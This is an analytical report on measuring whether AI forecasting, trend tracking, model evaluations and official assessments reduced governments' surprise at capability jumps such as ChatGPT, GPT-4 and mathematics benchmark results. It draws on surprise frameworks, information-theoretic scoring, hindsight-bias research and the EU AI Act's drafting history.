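# Measuring whether early-warning efforts made decision makers less surprised by AI

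## What it means to be surprised by AI, and what was built to prevent it

Early warning about artificial intelligence (AI) tries to tell people what AI systems can do before they are released, or what they will soon be able to do. It grew into a small field after about 2021. Forecasters put probabilities on future test results, research groups plotted the pace of progress, companies and government institutes tested new models for dangerous abilities, and expert panels wrote official assessments. Much of this work is meant for people who can act on a warning, such as ministers, regulators, legislators, central bankers and company leaders. The hope is that they will be less surprised by a capability jump, meaning a result that is well above the earlier trend or that crosses a threshold that matters for a decision.

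It is harder to tell whether early warnings made decision makers less surprised than whether the forecasts were accurate. A minister might learn that a company has built a model able to find and exploit flaws in widely used software. The minister's department has paid for three years of capability tracking, but the minister is still alarmed, calls a meeting and wants a paper by Friday. We can't tell from the meeting whether the tracking made the news less of a shock than it would otherwise have been, because a well-briefed minister might call one too. Officials' later recollections won't settle the question either, for reasons psychologists have studied since the 1970s. The same problem arises with every large jump in AI capability from ChatGPT in 2022 to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

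### Surprise as a gap between belief and event

*An analytical framework for postmortems of European foreign policy* (Ikani, Guttmann and Meyer, 2020) defines surprise as the degree to which a person, group or government unit recognises that an important event contradicts what it had assumed, judged or expected. The paper developed this definition for cases such as the Arab uprisings and Russia's annexation of Crimea, after which European governments faced the charge that they should have seen the events coming.

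Because the definition uses the word "recognises", an official who never hears of a new model, or who hears of it but misses what it means, does not count as surprised, however wrong their expectations were. Low surprise can therefore come from either foresight or inattention, and the two look much the same from outside.

The definition also leaves out whether the surprise was excusable and how well the government coped, though people often include both when they talk about surprise. Ikani and colleagues point out that a government can be taken completely unawares and still manage the consequences, because soldiers and emergency services are useful in many kinds of crisis. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, instead count a development as a strategic surprise only if it calls for a major response, and they accept that this makes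 the label partly a matter of policymakers' discretion. Their definition may suit a planner deciding what to prepare for, but it does not suit measurement, because a government that dismissed a development it had not foreseen would count as unsurprised.

Ikani and colleagues grade surprise along three dimensions, which they treat as adding up to an overall degree.

| Dimension | Perfect surprise | Significant surprise | Partial surprise |
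|---|---|---|---|
| Dissonance: how far the event departs from prior belief | Nobody had considered it, and beliefs need rebuilding | People had considered it and thought it impossible or very unlikely | People had thought it possible but unlikely, and a modest correction is enough |
| Scope: how many features of the event were unexpected | The general threat and its particulars | All the most relevant particulars, though people knew of the general threat | Some important particulars |
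| Spread: how many of the relevant people it caught out | The whole government, analysts and decision makers alike | Most analysts and decision makers | Only some of them |

How much dissonance an event causes depends on what a person expected beforehand. Suppose three officials learn that a language model, a program trained to predict text, has solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The one who had never wondered whether such a program could do mathematics has to revise their whole view of what these programs can do. The one who had expected it in the 2040s has a large correction to make, and the one who had given it a one-in-five chance has a small one.

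A surprise can be large in scope even when its dissonance is modest. A health ministry may have known for years that AI could one day help people make biological weapons. If a model that can do so then comes from an unexpected company, two years early and free to download, the ministry will have foreseen none of the details it needs for its response. In the table's terms, it had strategic notice but still suffered a significant surprise.

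DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, is an example of uneven spread. According to Langan Riekhof and Lin, it shocked the US policy community but not most AI researchers. Publications, patents and commercial activity had shown the progress of Chinese laboratories as it happened, but officials talked too rarely with the people who followed it. Langan Riekhof and Lin did not quantify either group's expectations, so the contrast is a judgement, but it shows why "was the United States surprised?" is a poor question. Ikani and colleagues add that spread can also be uneven within one ministry, since senior officials sometimes discount what their juniors tell them.

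Ikani and colleagues propose two signs of surprise that an outsider could observe. One is a sudden shift of attention and resources towards the event, and the other is the acceptance of new claims about its facts and causes. The minister above, for example, might clear their diary, set up a new unit with borrowed staff, and change the official line overnight. Ikani and colleagues also warn that a lack of policy change or preventive action is not a reliable indicator. A government may have seen the event coming but found no realistic option, or none that seemed worthwhile. It may also have been surprised but unable to pass a law for a year. The two proposed signs can mislead too, because a minister who had already planned for the event may shift resources faster than one who had not.

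Ikani and colleagues also want surprise measured immediately after an event, but concede that a threat that develops slowly may have no clear moment of arrival. AI models pose this problem because people learn about a new ability at different times. Company staff see it during training, outside testers may see it weeks later, a few officials hear in confidence, and everyone else reads the announcement. If a study dates everything from the public release, some people will look far-sighted when they only had the information earlier.

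### Four families of early-warning effort

Forecasts are the oldest kind of early-warning effort. Metaculus, a website where volunteers put probabilities on questions with fixed closing dates, has run since 2015. In August 2021, the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters, through the company Hypermind, to predict how well AI systems would do on standard tests over the following four years. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran a tournament that compared AI experts with "superforecasters", people with unusually good records on earlier questions. These forecasts include dates and numbers, which makes them easier to check against what happened.

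Trend tracking relies less on human judgement. Epoch AI, a research group founded in 2022, collects data on the computing power behind AI models and on their test results. METR, a nonprofit that began that year as a team within another organisation, introduced a now widely used measure, the time horizon, in March 2025. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. A line fitted to past time horizons can be extended to estimate when AI systems will reach a longer one.

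Evaluations test models that already exist. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test their own models before release, and between September 2023 and May 2024 each published a policy tying the results to safeguards. Britain opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the United States announced a counterpart the same month. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, and the American one has become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Evaluations give the most reliable knowledge but the shortest notice, often only weeks, and at first only a few people see the results.

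Official assessments summarize the findings of the other families in language a cabinet can use. The best known is the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the summit Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and is chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full one in January 2025. National bodies write such assessments too. For example, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published one in January 2024 on how AI would affect the threat from hackers.

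A warning cannot reduce a decision maker's surprise until it reaches them. The important measure is therefore lead time, the interval between a usable warning reaching the right desk and the event itself, which can be zero even if experts wrote the warning years before. In a well-documented example, the European Union's intelligence analysis centre, INTCEN, produced a paper that correctly anticipated key aspects of the Arab uprisings three years ahead. *The underlying causes of strategic surprise in EU foreign policy* (Ikani and Meyer, 2022) explains that INTCEN's paper had little measurable effect because few people received it, EU institutions had no procedure for handling early warnings, and the phrase "worst case scenarios" in its title suggested that the contents were improbable. INTCEN also usually classified its reports, even those compiled from open sources, and EU delegations in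 the Middle East and North Africa had neither the secure equipment nor the reading rooms to access them. Confidential test results for an unreleased AI model could easily fail to reach decision makers for similar reasons.

### The quantity to be estimated

The effect of an early-warning effort on a decision maker is a difference:

reduction in surprise = surprise without the effort − surprise with the effort

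Evaluators can observe only the second term, and only imperfectly. They can see roughly how alarmed the minister was after three years of briefings, but how alarmed the same minister would have been that morning without them is a counterfactual. The briefings may have helped a great deal even if the minister was very alarmed, if the alternative was panic. A calm minister may not have benefited at all if the newspapers would have taught them as much.

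A fall in surprise over time does not show that early-warning efforts worked. Ministers in 2026 have used chatbots, read about AI daily and heard from lobbyists on every side, so they would probably be harder to shock than ministers in 2022 even if nobody had run a forecasting tournament. Early-warning efforts can also increase surprise. Langan Riekhof and Lin note that the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, years earlier than US intelligence estimates had anticipated. An official who trusted those estimates may have been more shocked than one who had never read them. An AI trend line that is too shallow, or a test that misses an ability the model has, could have the same effect.

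Nobody can observe surprise directly, so researchers have to work with four proxies. The first is stated expectations, which are dated records, made before an event, of what someone thought would happen. They come closest to measuring surprise itself, but ministers seldom leave any with a number attached. Reactions, from emergency meetings to falls in share prices, show that an event was news to somebody, but they reflect its importance as well as surprise. The timing of policy shows whether a government acted before or after a jump, though the warning from Ikani and colleagues about inaction applies here. Comparisons between decision makers who received a warning and similar ones who did not are the only proxy that bears directly on the missing term, and they need a study design that makes the two groups alike.

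### Putting numbers on surprise

Where someone did state a probability, information theory supplies a measure. The surprise of an event, in bits, is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the person had given to it:

bits of surprise = −log₂(p)

An event that a person had given a 50% chance carries 1 bit of surprise, the same as a tossed coin landing heads. An event given 10% carries 3.3 bits, slightly more than three heads in a row, and one given 1% carries 6.6 bits. Suppose that briefings had raised a minister's probability for some event from 1% to 10%, and the event then happened. The briefings would have reduced the minister's surprise from 6.6 bits to 3.3. A minister who still feels badly surprised may therefore have gained a lot from them.

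The measure goes to infinity as the stated probability approaches zero, and it can't be calculated for a perfect surprise, where nobody had considered the event and so nobody had stated a probability. It also depends on how one describes the event. "Some company will release a model with dangerous hacking skills this year" should get a higher probability than the same sentence with the company's name and the month filled in, so the detailed version always produces more bits of surprise. A fair comparison between two people has to use the same question for both, with the wording fixed before the outcome is known.

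Someone who always predicts a capability jump will register few bits of surprise when one happens, so the measure should also count the periods without a jump. For example, suppose four ministers each state the probability of a jump at the start of every quarter for ten quarters, and jumps occur in two of them.

| Stated probability of a jump | Bits in a quarter with a jump | Bits in a quarter without one | Average over the ten quarters |
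|---|---|---|---|
| 90% every time | 0.15 | 3.32 | 2.69 |
| 2% every time | 5.64 | 0.03 | 1.15 |
| 20% every time | 2.32 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 70% before the two jumps, 5% otherwise | 0.51 | 0.07 | 0.16 |

The permanently alarmed minister is barely surprised by the jumps but still has the worst total, worse even than the complacent minister's, because each of the eight quiet quarters adds 3.32 bits of surprise. This measure is a proper scoring rule, meaning that people do best on average by stating what they really believe. If the true chance of a jump is p and a person states q, the average surprise is −p log₂ q − (1 − p) log₂(1 − q), which is smallest when q equals p, so overstating and understating the chance both raise it. The minister in the last row does best by far. The gap between that row and the one above it shows what an early-warning effort could hope to add, which is knowledge of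 when to worry, on top of a correct sense of how often. A study confined to famous jumps would leave out the quiet quarters and rank the alarmed minister first.

The other measure can be calculated without anyone's stated beliefs. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which searched the history of technology for sudden leaps, measured each leap by how many years earlier a result arrived than past progress had implied. In its example, a quantity that had been growing by two units a year stood at 600 five years ago, and an invention has now raised it to 800. At the old rate that increase would have taken 100 years, so the result came 95 years early.

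AI moves fast enough that months are the natural unit for measuring how far a model is ahead of trend. Suppose the best model in January has a time horizon of two hours, and horizons have been doubling every six months. On that trend, horizons would reach four hours in July and eight hours the following January, so a model that reaches eight hours in July is six months ahead. But if the true doubling time was four months, the trend would have reached eight hours in September, and the model is only two months ahead. With few data points, the two trends may be hard to tell apart. Ship sizes are an extreme example of how much the choice of trend can matter. AI Impacts estimated that the steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of Royal Navy battleships, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, which steepens over time.

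The choice of scale also matters, because an event can transform a field and still look small on a chart that spans centuries. AI Impacts counted a leap as notable only if it amounted to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the present era of AI, did not meet that threshold when compared with the previous two years of competition results. No chess program between 1984 and 2018 met it either.

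It is useful to measure both how many months ahead of trend a result came and how many bits of surprise it caused a particular person. A result exactly on trend can still surprise a minister by six bits if nobody showed them the trend. Tracking could remove that kind of surprise entirely. A result a year ahead of trend would have surprised the trackers too, so a minister's surprise at it is weak evidence that the briefings failed.

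### Hindsight bias, and the trouble with asking afterwards

Most decision makers never wrote down a probability, and asking them later what they had expected is unreliable. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed why in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003). Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and gave probabilities for four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups read the same passage with a last sentence that reported one of the outcomes as true. Each of these four groups was given a different outcome, so three of them received false information.

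Students who did not know the outcome put the probability of a British victory at 33.8% on average, compared with 57.2% among those who had read that the British won. Fischhoff found the same effect in all 24 of his comparisons, across four events, whether the reported outcome was true or false. Reading that an outcome had occurred raised its estimated probability by an average of 10.8 percentage points and roughly doubled its odds. The effect was stronger for outcomes that had seemed less likely, which makes capability jumps harder to study.

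Surprise at the British victory, measured in bits, fell from about 1.6 to 0.8 once students knew of it, even though nobody had warned them. A researcher who interviewed them only afterwards would have found them half as surprised, and might have credited an early-warning effort with the difference.

In a second experiment, Fischhoff told students the outcome and asked them to answer as if they had not known it. This helped little, and the average rise was still 9.2 points. When he asked others to guess what uninformed students had answered, the rise was 8.7 points, so an outside investigator reconstructing what a minister thought beforehand can make the same error as the minister. The study closest to the case of an interviewed official is one that Fischhoff ran with Ruth Beyth around President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Before the trips, people gave probabilities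 for events such as a meeting with Mao. Between two weeks and six months afterwards, they tried to recall those probabilities. For events they believed had happened, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had.

Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a successful one by Chen and colleagues in 2021, with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and an effect of only 0.12 when they pooled all their comparisons. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, took three successive judgements from each participant and reproduced the bias both as a difference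 between groups and as a shift within one person. The direction of the bias seems secure enough, but its size clearly varies with the task and the people, so nobody can correct what officials say by subtracting a standard amount. In his own retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff concludes that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but he has some hope for helping them reconstruct how things looked at the time.

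Self-interest may also distort how people remember their surprise. Ikani and colleagues suggest that analysts tend to understate how surprised they were, because surprise implies professional failure. Decision makers may unconsciously overstate their surprise, because the belief that nobody could have known excuses them for not acting on something they had thought possible. Langan Riekhof and Lin describe a similar incentive in public inquiries, where attention to warning failures lets policymakers deflect blame for their own inaction.

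If that is right, an analyst's two errors add up, while a minister's work against each other, and the direction of their net effect is unknown. People who work on early warning are analysts in this sense, so their own accounts of it are likely to overstate its success. This argument is plausible but unproven. *Can knowledge of election results change recall of our predictions?*, a brain-imaging study of voters' memories, describes the evidence for motivational causes of hindsight bias as generally weak.

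Officials' answers also depend on how they are asked about surprise. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants' recalled expectations moved towards the outcome by 7.2 points on average, while their ratings of how foreseeable it had been fell by 12.6. So an official might sincerely remember having half expected a new model and also insist that nobody could have foreseen it. An interviewer who asked only about expectations, or only about foreseeability, would miss this.

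Ikani and Meyer had to reconstruct what EU officials had thought years earlier. They first built a timeline of the public claims that think-tanks, campaign groups and newspapers had made at the time, then interviewed 55 officials chosen to differ in rank, location and political outlook. Interviewing a varied group helps against distortions that differ from person to person, but it does little against a bias they all share, for which researchers have to rely on the dated documents.

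## ChatGPT and GPT-4: how surprised governments were before dedicated tracking existed

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4, a much stronger model, on 14 March 2023. No government had an institute for testing AI models until Britain opened one in November 2023. The year before it opened is the closest thing to a baseline, because governments had almost no warning system of their own for these two major releases.

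The baseline is imperfect because volunteers on Metaculus and professionals at Hypermind were already forecasting AI progress, and AI Impacts had surveyed researchers in 2016 and mid-2022. But these efforts were small and had few readers in government. By contrast, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a panel of scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and forecasters whose views the Forecasting Research Institute now collects every month.

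### A jump in attention, then a jump in capability

ChatGPT changed what the public knew about language models far more than it changed what the models could do. OpenAI had offered developers access to GPT-3, an earlier language model, since June 2020. To build ChatGPT, it took a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training in early 2022, trained it further for conversation, and put it on a free website. Developers had been able to use a closely related model since March 2022. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that 100 million people used ChatGPT in January 2023.

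Most of the abilities an official saw when trying ChatGPT that December had therefore been on sale for eight months. Any ministry could have discovered them that much earlier by paying for a developer account. But nobody could have bought advance knowledge of the public's reaction, which OpenAI's own staff later told journalists had surprised them.

GPT-4's jump in capability surprised some people who already knew ChatGPT. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, describes an economics professor who bet in early 2023 that no AI would reliably get an A in his exam before 2029. He conceded three months later, when GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. He already knew ChatGPT well when he made the bet, so unfamiliarity with it does not explain his mistake. Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us*, written by a grantmaker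 in the field, reports that GPT-4's programming and reasoning surprised many researchers who had used the free version of ChatGPT. These reports come from private conversations recalled later, but admissions of surprise carry some weight because hindsight bias tends to make people understate how surprised they were.

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public. When governments were just starting to discuss ChatGPT, OpenAI's staff and a few outside testers had already known for months about GPT-4, which was a larger advance.

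### Draft laws as stated expectations

Ministers did not write down probabilities for developments like ChatGPT and GPT-4. However, governments produced dated draft laws and strategies that show what they thought was worth planning for. These records are imperfect, since a draft law contains only what its negotiators could agree on, but nobody can change them afterwards.

The European Union's AI Act is the best case because its text went through so many versions. In its *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021), the European Commission set out to address "risks of specific uses of AI" and sorted them into four levels. For example, software for screening job applicants would be high-risk, and a spam filter would be minimal-risk. This scheme assumes that someone can say in advance what a system is for. When the proposal was published, GPT-3 had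 already been available for ten months, and people were using it to write code, adverts and poems.

The Commission proposed that chatbot providers should have to tell people when they were talking to a machine. The Library of Congress, in *European Union* (2021), describes this as one of the transparency rules for certain low-risk systems. A general chatbot like ChatGPT would have needed little more than this disclosure. The Commission expected AI to change, calling it a "fast evolving family of technologies" in its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021), but did not foresee the change that would cause trouble for its categories.

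| Date | Text | Treatment of general-purpose AI | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission's proposal | No separate category | 19 months before ChatGPT |
| 29 November 2021 | Slovenian draft in the Council | Outside the law unless combined with a high-risk application | 12 months before ChatGPT |
| 13 May 2022 | French draft in the Council | Inside the law if it may be used as a high-risk system | 6 months before ChatGPT |
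| 6 December 2022 | Council's agreed position | A title of its own, with detailed duties to follow later | 6 days after ChatGPT |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament's position | Duties on "foundation models", whatever their use | 3 months after GPT-4 |
| 9 December 2023 | Provisional agreement | Duties on all general-purpose models, and more for the most powerful | 9 months after GPT-4 |

The Council, where national governments negotiate EU law, took up general-purpose AI a year before ChatGPT. A Council of the EU progress report (2022) records that Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, presented its draft to a working party on 30 November 2021. The draft, which the think tank Open Future quotes in *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), defined general-purpose systems by functions such as translation, question answering and audio or video generation. So national officials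 had a fair description of the coming products, and the draft proposed leaving those products mostly alone. A few outsiders noticed, including a contributor to *How do they define general purpose AI systems?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, who welcomed the draft as the first time that regulating general AI had been "on the table".

France took over the presidency in January 2022 and reversed the Slovenian approach that May. According to Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022), the new draft justified the change by the "peculiar nature" of these systems and the need to share responsibilities fairly. For example, a small firm that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model can't easily answer for how the model was made. This argument was about who should handle compliance and did not depend on the models becoming more powerful.

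The Council adopted its position on the AI Act six days after ChatGPT's release, announcing in *General Approach on AI Act* (2022) that it had struck "a delicate balance". Digital Policy Alert, in *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act including local operations requirement*, notes that the text has a new title on general-purpose AI. National officials had finished the text in November, so it effectively records what European governments thought just before ChatGPT. They expected general-purpose AI to matter enough for a title in the law, but thought the detailed duties could wait for a consultation and an impact assessment.

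The European Parliament had paid the subject less attention. Niestadt's *Artificial intelligence act* lists the briefings on the law by the Parliament's research service, which covered facial recognition in 2021, healthcare and regulatory sandboxes in June 2022, and general-purpose AI for the first time in March 2023. Three months later, the Parliament voted for duties on the makers of foundation models (large models that others can adapt to many tasks) that would apply however the models were used.

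That idea nearly failed when France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for foundation models in November 2023. The Council's presidency was still circulating its note on *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023) on 28 November. The Council and the European Parliament reached a deal after three days of talks, according to the Council's press release, reposted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World in *Council of the EU summary of AI Act agreement* (2023). They agreed to presume that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

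Britain's main AI strategy from before ChatGPT makes it harder to judge how surprised the government was. The National AI Strategy, a ten-year plan published in September 2021, 14 months before ChatGPT, said that the government took seriously the long-term risk of artificial general intelligence that did not share human aims, and that the government should monitor AI progress in a more precise and timely way. But the strategy gave no date or probability for that risk, and it created no body to test models. On 29 March 2023, two weeks after GPT-4, a government white paper still proposed to leave AI to existing regulators without new legislation.

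ChatGPT and GPT-4 did not completely surprise the EU or the UK government. Both had already written about the general idea of such systems, but had treated it as something to deal with later.

### What AI researchers expected

AI Impacts left a more precise record of what specialists thought. For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, it contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 of them (17%) replied between 12 June and 3 August 2022. It repeated the survey in October 2023, inviting authors from six venues and offering them $50 each, and 2,778 replied, or 15% of those it reached (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The first survey closed before ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released, the second took place after both, and most of their questions are identical.

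The main question concerns "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities, for example a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year when the average reached 50%. That year describes the averaged curve and may not match any individual researcher's answer, although people often call it the median date. Other respondents answered a similar question about the full automation of all occupations.

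| Year with a 50% chance | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

The first date moved 13 years closer between the last two surveys, after moving by only one year over the previous six years. People who use all their evidence should not be able to predict which way their forecasts will move, because they would have moved them already. A large shift therefore suggests that the researchers learned something they did not expect.

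The size of a forecast revision does not alone measure how surprised researchers were, because it depends on how much the news bears on the question as well as on how unlikely the news had seemed. A researcher who gave even odds to a model like GPT-4 appearing by 2023 would be surprised by only one bit when it appeared, but might still bring their forecast forward by a decade if they thought it settled an important argument.

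The shift was also much smaller for nearer goals. Across 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, the 50% date moved one year closer on average, and for 11 of them it moved further away. The year by which researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving moved only from 2029 to 2027. Nearer dates have less room to move, but researchers who had found existing models far stronger than they expected should have changed these forecasts more.

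The dates in these forecasts are unreliable because they depend so much on wording. In 2023, respondents asked for the year matching a given probability put high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those asked for the probability by a given year put it 34 years away. That gap is wider than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) combined the questions about tasks and occupations and used medians instead of averages, which moved the forecast from 2047 to 2073. The change between surveys is more reliable than the dates themselves, since AI Impacts used the same wordings and methods both times. Even the 34-year figure was shorter than the combined figure of 37 years from 2022. In the later journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that the shift was statistically significant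 among respondents asked for a year.

Another difficulty is that the 2022 and 2023 figures come from different people. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) shows why this matters. Its 2019 survey found no significant change from 2016 overall, but the participants recontacted from 2016 had moved their date from 2062 to 2076. That 14-year shift was in the opposite direction to the one between 2022 and 2023, with no event like ChatGPT to explain it, though AI Impacts points out that Zhang and colleagues had reworded many questions. The wider pool in 2023 seems not to have caused the shift from 2022, because researchers from the original two conferences gave similar answers to the rest.

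We also don't know whether the people who reply are typical. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract people who are optimistic about the field's potential. AI Impacts responds to this concern in its *FAQ* on the survey's methods, saying that it kept its invitations vague on purpose and that 95% of those who began the 2023 survey finished it. A constant bias would largely cancel out when we compare one survey with the next, unless ChatGPT changed who wanted to reply.

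Some individual questions come closer to measuring surprise. According to Planned Obsolescence, the researchers surveyed in mid-2022 expected AI to take years to write a high-school history essay or answer easily searchable questions better than an expert, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 did both within months. Professional forecasters had also underestimated language models in contests held in 2021 and 2022. But the survey counted a task as feasible if a top laboratory could manage it within a year of deciding to, and the GPT-3.5 models were already on sale. The researchers were therefore wrong partly because they didn't know what already existed, which simple tracking could have corrected.

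None of the respondents answered as ministers. Judging by their answers, governments probably also expected slower progress than occurred, since most officials knew less about the subject. But many officials may have had no expectations at all.

### How leaders reacted

Google's leaders were the first decision makers to show alarm. In December 2022 the *New York Times* reported that Google's management had declared a "code red", and in February 2023 the company announced a rival chatbot, Bard. Google had shown its own conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021, so its leaders already knew what such systems could do. They had more reason to be surprised by how many people wanted one, and by the threat to their search business, than by the technology itself.

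Governments moved more slowly. On 4 May 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House, and President Biden joined briefly. The meeting took place five months after ChatGPT's release but only seven weeks after GPT-4's. Seven companies made voluntary safety commitments in July, and Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October.

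Britain changed course more sharply. In April 2023, less than a month after the white paper, the government announced a £100 million taskforce on foundation models. In June it announced a global summit on AI safety, which met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, and the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. This fits both signs of surprise that Ikani and colleagues proposed. The government suddenly shifted money and attention, and ministers began to repeat claims about catastrophic risk that had received little emphasis in the white paper.

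It is much less clear what the governments were reacting to. Between March and May 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models, and leading researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction. A minister who convened a meeting that summer may have been responding to GPT-4, the letters, or the press. Ikani and colleagues recommend measuring surprise immediately after an event. By that standard, the White House meeting is poor evidence of surprise at ChatGPT.

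### Publicity or changed beliefs?

A sceptic could say that governments' reaction in 2023 shows how they respond to a popular product and is weak evidence of what they had believed before. The models had already been on sale, researchers barely changed their forecasts for specific tasks, and politicians called meetings once their voters were talking about chatbots.

Officials who reacted to ChatGPT's publicity could still have been genuinely surprised, however. An official who had never looked at GPT-3.5 could be wrong about it without yet being surprised. ChatGPT's fame made such people look, and they discovered that they had been wrong for months. The sceptic is right about officials who acted alarmed only because the public was.

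The dates support only half of the usual reply, which is that European legislators rewrote a settled draft and that nobody does such slow, laborious work for show. The Council's agreed text did change between December 2022 and December 2023, when governments that had postponed the details accepted immediate duties on the models themselves. But the Council had already brought general-purpose AI into the draft law in May 2022, so ChatGPT cannot have caused that change. The Parliament had not yet adopted a position when ChatGPT was released, so it had no settled draft to rewrite.

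The content of that change is better evidence than the fact that it happened. Lawmakers chose a threshold based on the computing power used in training, which is a rough guide to capability. If they had been worried only about a famous chatbot, they could have tightened the rules for chatbots instead. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about twice the threshold amount, while the model behind the original ChatGPT took about a quarter of it. The final rules therefore covered GPT-4, which was a jump in capability, but not the ChatGPT model that had brought the jump in attention. The Commission may also consider how many business users a model has.

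*General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) presents the Act as a shift from reactive to proactive governance. That fairly describes how the rules are meant to work on future models, but as an account of how the rules came about, it fits the French draft better than the duties added in 2023.

### Coding the episode

On the three dimensions from Ikani and colleagues, governments' surprise at ChatGPT and GPT-4 together comes out as significant, one step below perfect.

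| Dimension | Rating | Evidence for the rating | Evidence for a lower one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissonance | Significant | EU lawmakers gave up the premise that risk comes only from specific uses; Britain created an institute for a risk it had called long-term | The Council had already decided to cover general-purpose AI |
| Scope | Significant | Official texts did not foresee the timing, the speed of adoption or GPT-4's abilities | They did foresee chatbots, general-purpose systems and, in Britain, a risk from general AI |
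| Spread | Significant, with low confidence | Washington, London, Brussels and Google's leadership all changed course within a year | Some Council officials had worked on the issue since 2021, and Google knew the technology |

The Slovenian draft alone shows that the surprise was not total, though for some individuals it came close. Planned Obsolescence quotes the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who had expected anything like a human mind to take hundreds of years and said that the progress had "completely caught me off guard". In July 2023 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told a US Senate committee that he and many others had been surprised. Neither was a decision maker, and Bengio was asking for regulation, which gave him a reason to stress how fast AI was advancing.

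The rating for spread is the weakest because it is based on reactions. There is no known dated record from before November 2022 of what any minister expected from language models, and the officials who knew most were probably junior. A before-and-after comparison with a later episode would have the same gap.

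## Mathematics, 2021 to 2026: forecasters' stated probabilities against results

Forecasters, unlike ministers, have often written down what they expected from AI. They have done so repeatedly for mathematics since 2021, and these forecasts are easier to score than most because the tests mostly have right and wrong answers. If comparing stated expectations with results can measure surprise, it should work in mathematics.

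### The MATH and MMLU contests

Jacob Steinhardt's contest of August 2021 covered four benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models. MATH contains problems from competitions for strong American high-school students, and the model has to produce each answer itself. MMLU contains multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. The other two tested how well models recognize distorted images and actions in videos. For each benchmark, Hypermind's forecasters gave probability distributions for the best score that any model would reach by 30 June in each of the next four years. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool.

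When the contest opened, the best model solved 6.9% of MATH. The forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU they predicted 57.1%, and the result was 68%. Steinhardt (2022) reports in *AI forecasting one year in* that both results were in the far upper tails of the forecasts, outside the stated intervals. If those were 90% intervals with 5% on each side, the forecasters gave results that high at most a 5% chance, which is at least 4.3 bits of surprise for each. But progress on distorted images was somewhat slower than they had predicted.

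Almost all of the error on MATH came from the paper on Minerva, a Google language model trained on mathematical text. Planned Obsolescence notes that the paper appeared on 29 June 2022, one day before the deadline. The best published score until then was about 7%, so if the question had closed two days earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. But the forecasters had predicted 52% for June 2025, so Minerva came about three years ahead of their forecast. An evaluator who looked at a single deadline could therefore have found the forecasts too high or too low, depending on its date.

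Part of the error came from Hypermind's software, which limited how widely forecasters could spread their probabilities. Eli Lifland, a participant with a good forecasting record, commented under Steinhardt's post that there was a 40% chance his MMLU interval would have contained the result without the limit. He was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, about $2,500 to predict the 2026 MATH score using software without the limit. Minerva's 2022 score was around the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

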